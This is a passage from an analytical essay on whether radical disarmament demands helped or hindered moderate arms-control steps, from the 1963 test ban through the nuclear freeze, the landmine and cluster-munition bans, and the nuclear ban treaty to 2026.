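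Cousins also directed a citizens' campaign for the treaty in the United States. The public already agreed with him before the Moscow talks began, according to *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963). The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September.

None of this shows that radicals helped Cousins. He first met Khrushchev because Pope John XXIII wanted better relations between the Vatican and the Kremlin. Nothing in Wittner's account suggests that Kennedy used Cousins because he seemed preferable to the unilateralists.

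### Labour's vote for unilateral disarmament

While SANE was seeking a treaty, CND's supporters were trying to win over Britain's Labour Party. They succeeded on 5 October 1960, when Labour's conference at Scarborough voted for unilateral nuclear disarmament against the wishes of the party leader, Hugh Gaitskell. The Press' *Opposing Labour Leaders in Britain* (1960) attributed his defeat to the block votes of the biggest trade unions, whose leaders could cast hundreds of thousands of votes at once. Gaitskell lost all four votes on defence, though World Socialist Movement's *The Leader and the Labour Party* noted that none of the majorities was large.

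Gaitskell promised to reverse the decision, and his allies began a well-organised lobbying campaign. Unions soon began to switch sides. The Press' *H-Bomb Ban* (1961) reported in May that the shop workers' union, which had 328,000 conference votes, had rejected a "ban-the-bomb" resolution. The executive of the railwaymen's union, which had 297,000, was recommending that its members abandon unilateralism. The party voted heavily against unilateral disarmament at Blackpool that October.

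Labour had spent a year fighting over defence, and the unilateralists had lost their largest institutional supporter. This was clearly a defeat for the absolutists, but it is less certain that they also harmed the moderates. Labour was in opposition until 1964, so its quarrel could not block a test ban, and a Conservative government signed the treaty in 1963.

Some intermediate positions did quite well during the dispute. Richard Crossman and Walter Padley proposed a "middle way" between Gaitskell and the unilateralists. The Spectator reported that the shop workers' conference backed collective security through NATO by a very small majority, but backed party unity based on the Crossman–Padley plan by a far larger majority.

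The Labour politician Roy Jenkins (1961), in *A Decade of Programmes*, also reported that the leadership lost a vote at Blackpool on Polaris, the American missile submarines based in Scotland. Delegates rejected complete disarmament but opposed their leaders on one weapon. A contrast effect could explain this, because opposing a missile base looks mild beside giving up every nuclear weapon. The delegates might also have disliked having the base in Scotland regardless of what the unilateralists said.

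### Forsberg's proposal for a freeze

American peace groups chose a more popular demand in the 1980s. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed in her 1980 "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them.

The proposal was a deliberate compromise. Wittner explains in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that several peace groups were already calling for the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons on its own. In December 1979, Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the groups asked both sides to halt. Under her plan, the two governments could maintain their existing weapons and replace worn-out ones with the same type until they had negotiated reductions.

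The freeze was a moderate demand compared with abolition, but it was absolutist in that it asked for an indefinite halt, and it was radical by the standards of professional arms controllers. The agreements they had negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) limited missiles and bombers but allowed both sides to modernise within those limits, whereas a freeze would have stopped modernisation.

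Arms controllers disagreed about whether the freeze would help them. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* describes one group that feared a freeze would take years to negotiate and divert attention from SALT II, which both governments had signed but the Senate had not approved. Another group shared these doubts about the freeze as policy but endorsed it anyway, hoping for a radical flank effect in which the campaign would push President Reagan back into negotiations.

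The freeze campaign had chosen a popular demand. In an April 1982 poll, 74% of respondents supported a freeze that applied to both superpowers and that each could verify. That June, nearly a million people demonstrated in New York.

### European unilateralists and the zero option

Reagan faced pressure from Western Europe before the freeze became a national issue in the United States. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach Western Europe. In 1979 NATO responded by deciding to deploy American cruise and Pershing II missiles while offering negotiations. Many Europeans opposed the new missiles, and some wanted their countries to disarm unilaterally.

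In a passage that History News Network quotes, Reagan later recalled that his first secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted to start talks fairly soon, partly because of "growing political sentiment in favor of unilateral disarmament" in West Germany and elsewhere in Europe. This is the strongest evidence of a positive radical flank effect in either period, because someone with the power to block a moderate step named an absolutist demand as one reason for it.

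Reagan's account is limited evidence, because he was remembering the decision years later and describing Haig's motives as well as his own. NATO had also already promised negotiations in 1979, and the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, was pressing Reagan to keep that promise. The unilateralists may have made Schmidt's request more urgent, but he had reason to make it without them.

In late 1981 Reagan offered the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union eliminated all its SS-20s. He was demanding the complete removal of one class of weapon while building up his own arsenal. Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* cites John Lewis Gaddis's observation that most people at the time saw the offer as a way to stalemate arms control. The Soviet Union would have had to give up missiles it had already deployed in return for ones NATO had not.

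The Wilson Center reports that Wittner links the zero option to public protest. This is compatible with the explanation that the offer was meant to be refused, because an offer can be designed to reassure voters even if the other side will probably refuse it. If that was the intention, the protesters changed what the government proposed in public before they changed what it was willing to accept.

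### What Congress did with the freeze

On 10 March 1982 Edward Kennedy, Mark Hatfield and two members of the House introduced freeze resolutions in Congress. Reagan opposed them and backed an alternative that also called for a "freeze", but only after both sides had cut their forces to an equal, lower level.

| Date | Chamber | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | House | 204–202 | Rejected a freeze followed by reductions, then passed the alternative |
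| 4 May 1983 | House | 278–149 | Passed a heavily amended freeze resolution |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate | 58–40 | Set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment |

The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but opponents had added many amendments. One required the freeze to end if reductions did not follow within a specified period. Others protected nuclear weapons research and required American forces to be made more survivable. Both sides claimed victory. The resolution was not legally binding, so a member of Congress could support it and still vote to fund the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that an actual freeze would have stopped.

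Some moderate senators then proposed a "build-down". In its first version, the United States and the Soviet Union would each retire two old warheads for every new one they deployed. Both could keep modernising, but their arsenals would shrink as they did so. The sponsors were dissatisfied with the freeze and thought Reagan was asking too much of the Soviet Union in negotiations.

The build-down is a plausible example of a positive effect. After the freeze had nearly passed the House, supporters of the build-down offered it to senators who had voted against the freeze but wanted an arms control measure they could support. By the time it reached the Senate floor, Reagan's negotiators had added a more detailed version to their own proposals. The Senate voted 84–13 against setting it aside, on condition that its sponsors then withdraw it.

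The moderates had therefore changed the government's negotiating position, probably with help from the freeze campaign. But they hadn't obtained an agreement with the Soviet Union, and adding the build-down to the American proposals didn't remove any warheads.

Reagan's Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) are harder to attribute to the freeze campaign. Maar writes that the administration first announced them in the autumn of 1981, before the freeze resolutions reached Congress. On 31 May 1982, less than three months after the resolutions, Reagan announced that the talks would open in June. The campaign may have brought the opening date forward or changed how Reagan presented the talks, but it can't have been the only cause of the decision to hold them.

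### How moderate offers can absorb a movement

A government can also draw supporters away from a radical movement by making a moderate offer. A credible promise of arms reductions might satisfy people who backed the freeze mainly because they feared nuclear war.

Reagan's advisers discussed among themselves how to co-opt or neutralise the freeze movement. Maar found a 1982 memo in which James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, warned that unless the administration adopted the "freeze language" it would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement". Another adviser, Red Cavaney, wrote that they could not easily neutralise the movement and should avoid ridiculing people whose support for the freeze might have moral roots. He recommended working through the media and sympathetic think tanks. In public, the administration agreed that nuclear war would be terrible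 and presented its own policies as the way to prevent one.

Maar argues that politicians also weakened the campaign by using its popularity to win elections while diluting its resolution. In 1983 Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend against nuclear missiles, and Maar thinks this took away much of the movement's remaining momentum. In his 1990 book on the freeze, the political scientist David Meyer also emphasised how established politicians took up the issue and made it less threatening.

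These memos are strong evidence of what officials intended, but they don't prove that the strategy worked. Media coverage of the campaign fell quickly after 1983, for example, which could have reduced support by itself.

The campaign also lost congressional supporters through its own decisions, according to the National Academies. In December 1983 it began asking Congress to suspend funding for nuclear tests and new missiles, provided that the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. Members could no longer support the freeze and still vote for the MX. Some had evidently supported the earlier resolution only because it had no legal force, so they had no commitment for the moderate offers to weaken.

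The 1963 test ban had demobilized the movement behind it more completely. Wittner writes in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (Foreign Policy In Focus) that the nuclear powers moved their tests underground and that public pressure declined once fallout was no longer a major concern. He adds in *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (Peace Magazine) that many activists believed the nuclear crisis was over, while others were exhausted or turned to opposing the Vietnam War. Governments did not sign a comprehensive test ban until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

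The 1963 treaty largely achieved what opponents of fallout wanted, but campaigners for disarmament lost much of their public support. In the terms of the concession inequality, the treaty made a more drastic agreement less likely, whether or not governments signed it for that reason.

In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) expressed hope that the treaty might lead to more measures against the arms race. Calling a limit a first step can frighten officials who oppose the next one, but the Senate still approved this treaty easily. One reason may be that the administration had accepted the Joint Chiefs of Staff's conditions on continued testing, which gave assurance that the next limit would not follow soon.

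### Who deserves credit for the INF Treaty

In 1987, six years after Reagan proposed the zero option, it became the basis of a treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. By then the freeze campaign had lost most of its influence in Congress, so direct American protest is a poor explanation for the treaty's timing.

Wittner still believes that protest was essential. He points out that Reagan began saying "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, shortly after the freeze resolutions reached Congress. Reagan's communications director, David Gergen, recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Wittner takes that remark from a 1998 book by political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who also argued that public protest helped push American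 presidents into arms control talks.

Wittner's best evidence about Reagan himself is a private remark from the autumn of 1983, when Reagan told George Shultz, who had replaced Haig, that if "things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner connects this with the protests in the United States and Europe at the time. But "hotter" could also refer to relations with the Soviet Union, which were getting worse after it shot down a South Korean airliner. Some historians think Reagan had always hated nuclear weapons and needed no encouragement from protesters.

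Supporters of Reagan's military build-up argue instead that the Soviet Union had little reason to give up its SS-20s until NATO deployed its own missiles. A freeze would have prevented that deployment. Warrior Maven's *China's Nuclear Weapons Explosion* argues that it would therefore have left the Soviet missiles in place and made the 1987 treaty impossible. The freeze campaign also planned later reductions, but Soviet leaders would have had less to gain from them.

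This objection is serious against the freeze as a policy but much weaker against the campaign as a source of pressure, because the freeze never took effect and NATO deployed its missiles. Arms controllers who endorsed the campaign only to push Reagan into negotiating could accept the whole argument and still think they had been right to endorse it.

Military pressure also can't fully explain the Soviet decision. NATO's missiles began arriving in 1983, but the Soviet Union did not accept the zero option until after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. The change of leader is therefore the best single explanation of the timing.

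Wittner also finds his second route for the protesters' influence there. Gorbachev met Western peace activists, including leaders of the freeze campaign, and said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. He said this publicly, when he wanted Western support. If Wittner is right, the activists influenced Gorbachev by persuading him, not through a contrast effect.

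Reagan's original offer may have mattered as much to the treaty as either side's missiles. Once Gorbachev accepted the zero option, Reagan could hardly reject terms he had promoted since 1981. If European protest had encouraged Reagan to make the offer, the unilateralists helped to produce the treaty, even though they were no longer a major force when he signed it. The treaty banned one class of missile and left thousands of other nuclear weapons in place.

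## Landmines and cluster munitions, where a ban competed with weaker rules

For both landmines and cluster munitions, many governments were offered a total ban and a weaker text within a few years of each other. They could join either, both or neither, and they often explained their choices in public. No Cold War government had to choose between finished treaties abolishing and limiting nuclear weapons.

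The weaker texts came from the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members add protocols on particular weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*, members must agree to a new protocol by consensus, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. Supporters negotiated the two bans outside the CCW, so the major military powers couldn't block them.

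### A weak rule on landmines, then a ban

On 3 May 1996, CCW members amended their protocol on mines. Antipersonnel mines, which explode when a victim steps on or touches them, stayed legal with restrictions. For example, according to a US Department of Defense memo, apparently from 2020, American forces may scatter such mines from a distance only if the mines can destroy and deactivate themselves and common equipment can detect them.

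Campaigners and many governments thought these rules were inadequate. In *Letter to the Editor*, the Red Cross lawyer Lou Maresca traces the negotiations for a total ban to dissatisfaction with the "modest amendments" of 1996. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty bans the production, use, storage and transfer of antipersonnel mines.

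The ban treaty cannot have caused the 1996 amendments, which came first, but campaigners were already demanding a ban and may have put pressure on the negotiators. The sequence does show that a limited rule can fail to prevent a ban. The treaty opened for signature nineteen months after the amendments were adopted, so any government that had accepted them in the hope of satisfying the campaigners did not succeed.

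### Whether the mine ban moved the United States

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but in 2014 Barack Obama prohibited American forces from using antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. Army Technology reports that this brought the country closer to compliance, and that Donald Trump cancelled the policy during his first term.

Joe Biden restored the limit in June 2022. According to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*, his policy also banned developing, producing or acquiring the mines, and allowed exports only for clearance or destruction. But in 2024 he agreed to send mines to Ukraine, and approved a second batch twelve days after the first.

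Trump rescinded Biden's landmine policy in 2025. *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines*, a US Department of War memo dated 2 December, argues that mines help American troops fight larger enemy forces with fewer people. In it, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked for a new policy within 90 days. One of his aims was to lift the geographic limits, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

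For a time, the ban probably led the United States to accept stricter limits than the 1996 protocol required. Obama's directive included a promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" other countries to use or make the mines, which closely follows the treaty's wording. But that restraint depended on who was president, and even Biden abandoned part of it when Ukraine needed weapons. The protocol required much less than the ban, but only the protocol bound the United States, and the Defense Department memo treats it as a legal obligation.

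### How the cluster munitions ban started a rival negotiation

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some submunitions fail to explode and can kill civilians decades later.

At the CCW's 2006 review conference, Norway announced that it would seek a treaty on cluster munitions outside the CCW. The United States objected that this would undermine the CCW, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW* reports that in 2007 the United States reacted to Norway's initiative by reversing its position and calling for negotiations inside the CCW. The Acronym Institute likewise credits the initiative with having "galvanized the CCW into action".

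This is a positive radical flank effect on the agenda. The United States, which held a veto, had shown little interest in a limited agreement but began asking for one after other governments started work on a ban. Both organisations favour disarmament and may be inclined to credit the ban's supporters, but the order of events fits their account. The United States could not be forced to join a ban, but it may have feared that other countries would set the standard for judging its weapons.

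Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the weapons. In June the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, signed a policy requiring 99% of submunitions to explode on contact by 2018, according to the US Department of Defense's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008). The Pentagon still called cluster munitions "legitimate weapons with clear military utility". Given the timing, the ban probably prompted this milder rule, or at least hastened it.

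The rule never fully took effect. On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, the Pentagon postponed it indefinitely. Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions* quotes a spokesman saying that giving up the existing stocks would have created "a critical capability gap". In extreme situations, the new policy let commanders use weapons that did not meet the 1% standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017).

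Part of the 2008 policy still influences weapons design. Jacobs and Houlahan (2026), two members of Congress, asked Hegseth about a reported $210 million purchase of new cluster shells from the company Tomer. Common Dreams reports that the army wants less than 1% of the submunitions in these shells to fail. The United States is therefore buying a weapon that the ban prohibits, but to a failure standard that the country adopted just after the ban.

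### What the 2011 protocol would have prohibited

The CCW negotiations that began in reaction to the ban produced a draft protocol, which members considered in Geneva in November 2011. A June version, the United Nations' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2011), already contained the main rules.

| Type of cluster munition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Made before 1980 | Banned as soon as the protocol took effect for a country |
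| Made since 1980, without a safeguard | Banned, but a country could postpone compliance for eight years and then for up to four more |
| Made since 1980, with a safeguard such as a self-destruct device | Legal |
| Any age, with a failure rate of 1% or less | Legal |

The draft also exempted a few types, such as weapons for attacking ships or runways. The United Nations' *Draft Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011), dated 23 November, added conditions for countries that postponed compliance. They could use weapons that lacked safeguards only to defend their territory or honour existing security agreements, and only with a senior commander's approval. The protocol would also have restricted transfers and required countries to clear unexploded submunitions within ten years of the end of fighting, though they could extend that deadline.

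In *Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol* (2011), Phillip Spector, the head of the American delegation, said the draft protocol's 1980 rule would immediately prohibit more than 2 million of the 6 million cluster munitions in the US stockpile. That was more than the Dublin convention had prohibited for all its members combined. China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea gave the draft at least tacit support.

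### How ban supporters helped to defeat it

Norway, Austria and Mexico led the opposition, with support from the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Cluster Munition Coalition, the main campaign for the ban. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011), the opponents feared setting a precedent for governments to adopt a weaker agreement on a weapon when a stronger one already existed.

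The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) describes the conference's last afternoon, 25 November. The United States offered to delete most of the passages on using cluster munitions, because critics said these could be read as permission. The protocol would then have regulated stockpiles, production and transfers. Costa Rica's delegate, speaking for 50 states, said the new text would not regulate any form of use and would still allow production of weapons known to cause unacceptable harm. The president concluded that there was no consensus, and the conference dropped the protocol.

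The CCW negotiations in Geneva required consensus, so the ban's supporters had a veto too. Norway and its allies could not make Russia or the United States give up cluster munitions, but they could block a weaker rule there.

Some governments that had accepted the ban, including France, Australia and Germany, were willing to work with the draft protocol. Ireland's government told its parliament, the Oireachtas (2012), that it had seen value in binding countries that could not yet join the ban, provided the rules were strong and compatible with the ban. Denmark was among the 50 objectors, but its delegate said more work on a protocol would be worthwhile. Governments could therefore support a ban without blocking every compromise, and much of the dispute was about how weak this one was.

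The ban's supporters may not have been the only obstacle. Pakistan, which makes cluster munitions, had called the 1980 cutoff arbitrary and discriminatory.

### Whether the defeat reduced protection

The best argument for the protocol was that its alternative was no specific limit at all. In the US State Department's *CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions Would Have Immediate and Tangible Humanitarian Effect* (2011), the legal adviser Harold Koh said that countries unlikely ever to join the ban held 85 to 90% of the world's stocks. France's delegate argued that regulating a weapon doesn't make it legitimate, just as a ceiling on emissions doesn't endorse pollution up to that level.

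The opponents replied that the protocol would change little. Human Rights Watch (2011) told the conference that most munitions made before 1980 were near the end of their shelf life, so armies would have to discard them anyway. About two-thirds of the stocks held by countries outside the ban would remain usable, including the ones armies were more likely to fire. Human Rights Watch also argued that the protocol would increase use by giving those countries legal and political cover.

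The point about old munitions is persuasive and makes the American figure of 2 million much less impressive. The prediction of increased use is more speculative. India's delegate told the same meeting that using cluster munitions was lawful under existing rules, so producers didn't think they needed new permission. A protocol might still have made using the weapons less embarrassing, which matters if shame is the main thing restraining producers. By 2018 the United States had used cluster munitions in only one attack since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*. That record could reflect shame or the kinds of war the country was fighting.

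Part of the opponents' case looks weaker in hindsight. Participants had noted that the Pentagon's 2008 policy already met or exceeded the draft's requirements, which made a treaty seem unnecessary for the United States. In 2017 the Pentagon dropped that policy. A treaty obligation would have been harder to drop, but the draft allowed a long postponement. If the protocol had taken effect in 2013, the United States could have kept weapons without safeguards until 2025 and used them with a commander's approval, much as the 2017 policy allowed. The Senate would also have had to approve the protocol by a two-thirds vote, which Koh admitted would be a challenge.

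France's delegate called the outcome a gamble that the ban alone would restrain the use of cluster munitions. The ban has not stopped their use. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that they killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, among the highest annual totals on record. The protocol might not have prevented those casualties, because it allowed many modern types. But it would eventually have set a binding limit on any major producer that ratified it, so its defeat probably meant losing some protection.

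### Withdrawals from the bans

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania said they would recommend leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia and Belarus. The three Baltic states completed their withdrawal in December. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls these withdrawals the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. In 2025 Lithuania also became the first country to leave the cluster munitions ban.

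Ukraine is still a member of the Mine Ban Treaty but says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war. Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this.

A total ban leaves a government that feels threatened with few choices. Finland could not keep even a small number of self-destructing mines and remain a member, so it had to comply fully, break the rule or leave, and leaving took only six months. A treaty that allowed some mines might have kept it in. But the weaker American policies on mines and cluster munitions did not last either, so flexibility alone is not enough to keep limits in place. Some governments abandoned each kind of rule when they thought they might need the weapons. Still, most of the more than 160 countries that backed the mine ban have stayed in it, including Norway, which also borders Russia.

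The withdrawals also make the 1996 protocol look more useful than its critics expected. The protocol can still bind a country that leaves the mine ban, just as it binds the United States, which never joined the ban. The CCW has no equivalent protocol for cluster munitions, so when Lithuania left the cluster munitions ban, it was restrained mainly by the general laws of war. The draft protocol that failed in 2011 could have kept some limits on countries that later left the ban, a benefit that neither side emphasised at the time.

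### Why nuclear weapons are a harder case

Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty cite these two bans as precedents, but a government sacrifices much less by giving up mines or cluster munitions than by giving up nuclear weapons. Mines and cluster munitions help armies hold ground or destroy dispersed targets, while nuclear-armed governments believe that their arsenals deter attacks on the whole country.

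Armies can also use other weapons for much of what mines and cluster munitions do. A 2026 statement published by FCNL, a Quaker lobby group, calls cluster munitions a Cold War relic because more reliable and precise weapons are available. The cluster munitions ban leaves some of these substitutes legal, because its definition excludes certain weapons with only a few submunitions, such as the German SMArt 155 shell and the French and Swedish BONUS. A country could therefore join the ban and keep a modern weapon for some of the same targets. A ban on all nuclear weapons can't include a similar exception.

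Britain and France have joined both the mine ban and the cluster munitions ban. Neither has joined the nuclear ban treaty.

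## The nuclear ban treaty and step-by-step disarmament, 2010 to 2026

Nuclear-armed governments that reject a ban usually say they prefer to disarm "step by step". The steps include cuts in American and Russian warheads, a ban on all nuclear tests, and an end to the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for bombs. By the early 2010s many governments without nuclear weapons had lost patience with this approach. They wrote the nuclear ban treaty without the countries they wanted to disarm. Supporters hoped it would eventually shame those countries into giving up their weapons, while opponents warned that it would make the smaller steps harder.

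### How a sentence in 2010 led to a treaty

NPT members hold a review conference about every five years. In 2010 they agreed on a 64-point action plan, and their final document expressed concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. The Red Cross and the Swiss government had lobbied for that language. France objected at first but accepted it.

Three conferences on those consequences followed, in Oslo in March 2013, in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, and in Vienna that December. The Norwegian hosts limited the first to factual questions, such as whether relief agencies could cope with a nuclear explosion. At Nayarit, the Mexican chair closed by calling for a legally binding ban. This surprised even Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat in charge of the next conference, and pleased the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN),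 a coalition of campaign groups founded in 2007, which had chosen a simple ban treaty as its goal two years earlier.

In 2016, a UN working group recommended negotiations on a nuclear ban treaty. Negotiators adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 after about four weeks of talks. It entered into force in January 2021, and its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

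Much of the evidence about American motives in these years comes from Williams's *On Theories of Change* (2026), which draws on interviews with officials from the Obama and first Trump administrations. Williams works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the study was published by a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The officials were recalling events from as much as 14 years earlier, and they had their own records to defend. But they explained why they acted, while most accounts of the treaty rely on guesses about motives.

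### Why the United States went to Vienna

None of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states attended the Oslo or Nayarit conferences. The United States and Britain then sent delegations to the Vienna conference, and China sent a non-governmental representative. Since the call for a ban had come at Nayarit, this looks like a positive radical flank effect on access, with the radical demand prompting powerful governments to attend.

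The interviews only partly support that reading. Officials who wanted to attend argued that doing so would show openness before the 2015 NPT review and was an "opportunity to inject more realism into the process". The second argument suggests they were reacting to the ban, because they would have had less reason to steer a conference they considered harmless.

But the United States had shown some interest in the conferences before anyone there formally called for a ban. Before Nayarit, the State Department offered to send an expert on responding to nuclear incidents, but Mexico published the agenda without taking up the offer. Austrian officials also reassured the Americans that the Vienna conference would be fact-based and in line with the NPT. The United States seems to have gone to Vienna partly because it believed the conference was not about a ban.

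This access didn't last. Austria ended the conference with a pledge to "fill the legal gap" on prohibiting nuclear weapons, and many American officials felt misled. The American delegation had also offended participants by delivering its national statement straight after testimony from victims of nuclear tests. The United States took no part in the 2016 working group or the 2017 negotiations.

### A compromise that collapsed in 2015

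The draft final document of the 2015 NPT review conference is a better candidate for a positive flank effect, though the conference did not adopt it. The draft recommended a UN working group to identify "effective measures" for disarmament, including legal ones. It also mentioned humanitarian impacts more than a dozen times, more often than the 2010 document had.

Adam Scheinman, the American ambassador at the review, had worked on the proposal for the group. He wanted the group to operate by consensus, which would have let any nuclear-armed state block a recommendation. But he told Williams that he also saw it as a chance for more dialogue on how to disarm. Russia was less enthusiastic, and Austria thought the proposal didn't go far enough. The pressure for a ban probably helped persuade the United States to support a modest step inside the NPT.

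The conference failed because the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a deadline for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Ban supporters then took the idea of a working group to the UN General Assembly. In October 2015, states voted 138 to 12 to create one that could decide by majority. The nuclear-armed states did not take part in the group.

The compromise might have failed even without the Middle East dispute. Many ban supporters indicated that they would have rejected the draft because its disarmament language was too weak. A former White House official told Williams that, before the conference, a leader of the ban movement had refused to discuss further American measures, saying "I'm not interested in the U.S. doing more." This is one official's memory of one unnamed person and can't represent the whole movement, but it illustrates how a ban campaign can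 help produce a moderate offer and then refuse it.

### What governments offered after the treaty

The first Trump administration's initiative, Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, has the clearest connection to the ban. In 2017 the Livermore laboratory brought outside experts together with Christopher Ford, then a White House official, to discuss how to strengthen the NPT and engage with the ban treaty. The initiative grew out of those discussions. Ford told Williams that "not engaging was ceding intellectual terrain" to the ban's supporters.

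Here a senior official named the ban as a reason for acting, evidence that most claims of a radical flank effect lack. But he offered very little. Representatives of 42 countries met in July 2019 and formed three groups to discuss international institutions, reliance on nuclear weapons, and ways to reduce risk. They met again that November, but the format worked poorly over video calls during the pandemic.

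The initiative also moved the discussion towards the conditions that would have to improve before countries could disarm. Ban supporters considered this a diversion, because they regard disarmament as a duty that doesn't depend on conditions. In *The Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Perkovich (2017), a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had suggested a more demanding alternative, in which nuclear-armed states would design a model disarmament system, including inspection and enforcement, without promising to adopt it. He saw refusal even to attempt such a design as evidence of bad faith.

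In June 2019, Sweden launched the Stockholm Initiative, a group of sixteen governments without nuclear weapons. Its members included New Zealand, which had joined the ban treaty, and NATO countries that opposed the treaty, such as Germany. In 2020 the group published a list of "stepping stones" towards disarmament, including an extension of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

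The ban treaty gave Sweden a motive to propose smaller steps. A month after launching the initiative, the Swedish government announced that it would not sign the treaty for the time being, and the initiative let it show that it still cared about disarmament. But the INF Treaty was about to end and New START was due to expire in 2021, and a government worried about nuclear weapons could have proposed the same steps for that reason alone.

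On 3 January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states issued a joint statement repeating Reagan's line that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had reaffirmed the same sentence when they met in June 2021, and their meeting explains the statement more directly than the ban does. The humanitarian campaign's whole argument was about the effects of nuclear war, but the statement didn't mention the ban, and the five states had timed it for an NPT review that was due to open the next day until the pandemic delayed it.

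In late 2024 the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel to study the effects of nuclear war. The panel was another result of the humanitarian campaign, and it didn't need the nuclear-armed states' consent. It is the kind of modest measure that the Oslo conference had seemed likely to produce, but it doesn't limit any weapons.

### Whether the nuclear-armed states organised a boycott

The first claim of harm is that the campaign united the nuclear-armed states against it. Before the Oslo conference, the five recognised nuclear-armed states jointly said it would "divert discussion away from practical steps".

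Williams argues that "boycott" is the wrong word for their absence from these meetings. The American officials interviewed all rejected the term, some because "nobody cared enough" to organise one. But the same study contains evidence of coordination, including the joint statement and British government emails suggesting that Britain had planned to attend the Oslo conference but stayed away to preserve unity among the five. Officials also recalled that Russia was especially angry at the idea of the United States going to Nayarit, though they said this wasn't the deciding factor.

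The study goes further and argues that the organisers deliberately excluded the nuclear-armed states. That claim fits Mexico's handling of the agenda better than the treaty negotiations, which were open to every UN member, although the organisers had taken away the nuclear-armed states' veto.

Müller and Wunderlich (2020), in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, explain that after the 2015 failure, ban supporters deliberately chose to negotiate alone rather than make compromises that might have attracted the nuclear powers. Without those powers' expertise in taking weapons apart and checking the results, the negotiators left most of the treaty's verification details for later. Müller works at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt and served on German delegations to NPT reviews from 1995 to 2015. Wunderlich is a political scientist at the University of Duisburg-Essen.

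Williams thinks turning to a ban wasted a chance for nuclear-armed states and others to keep studying the effects of nuclear war together. That is plausible, since India, Pakistan and most NATO members attended at least one of the conferences. It is less clear that further conferences would have led to limits on weapons. Müller and Wunderlich report that at the 2015 review the nuclear powers either dismissed the humanitarian argument or said they were already doing everything necessary to reduce the risk.

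### Pressure on allies

The ban hardened the American position towards allies. In October 2016 the United States sent its NATO partners a paper that "strongly" encouraged them to vote against starting negotiations. Thomas Countryman, a senior State Department official, told Williams that success meant keeping allies out of the talks and then out of the treaty. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part. Its parliament had required the government to attend after a petition with 40,000 signatures, and the government then cast the only vote against the treaty.

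Some of the hardening had other causes. Norway, a NATO member, had been ICAN's main funder since 2010. Its central government stopped funding ICAN after a right-wing coalition won the election in autumn 2013, several months before the call for a ban at Nayarit.

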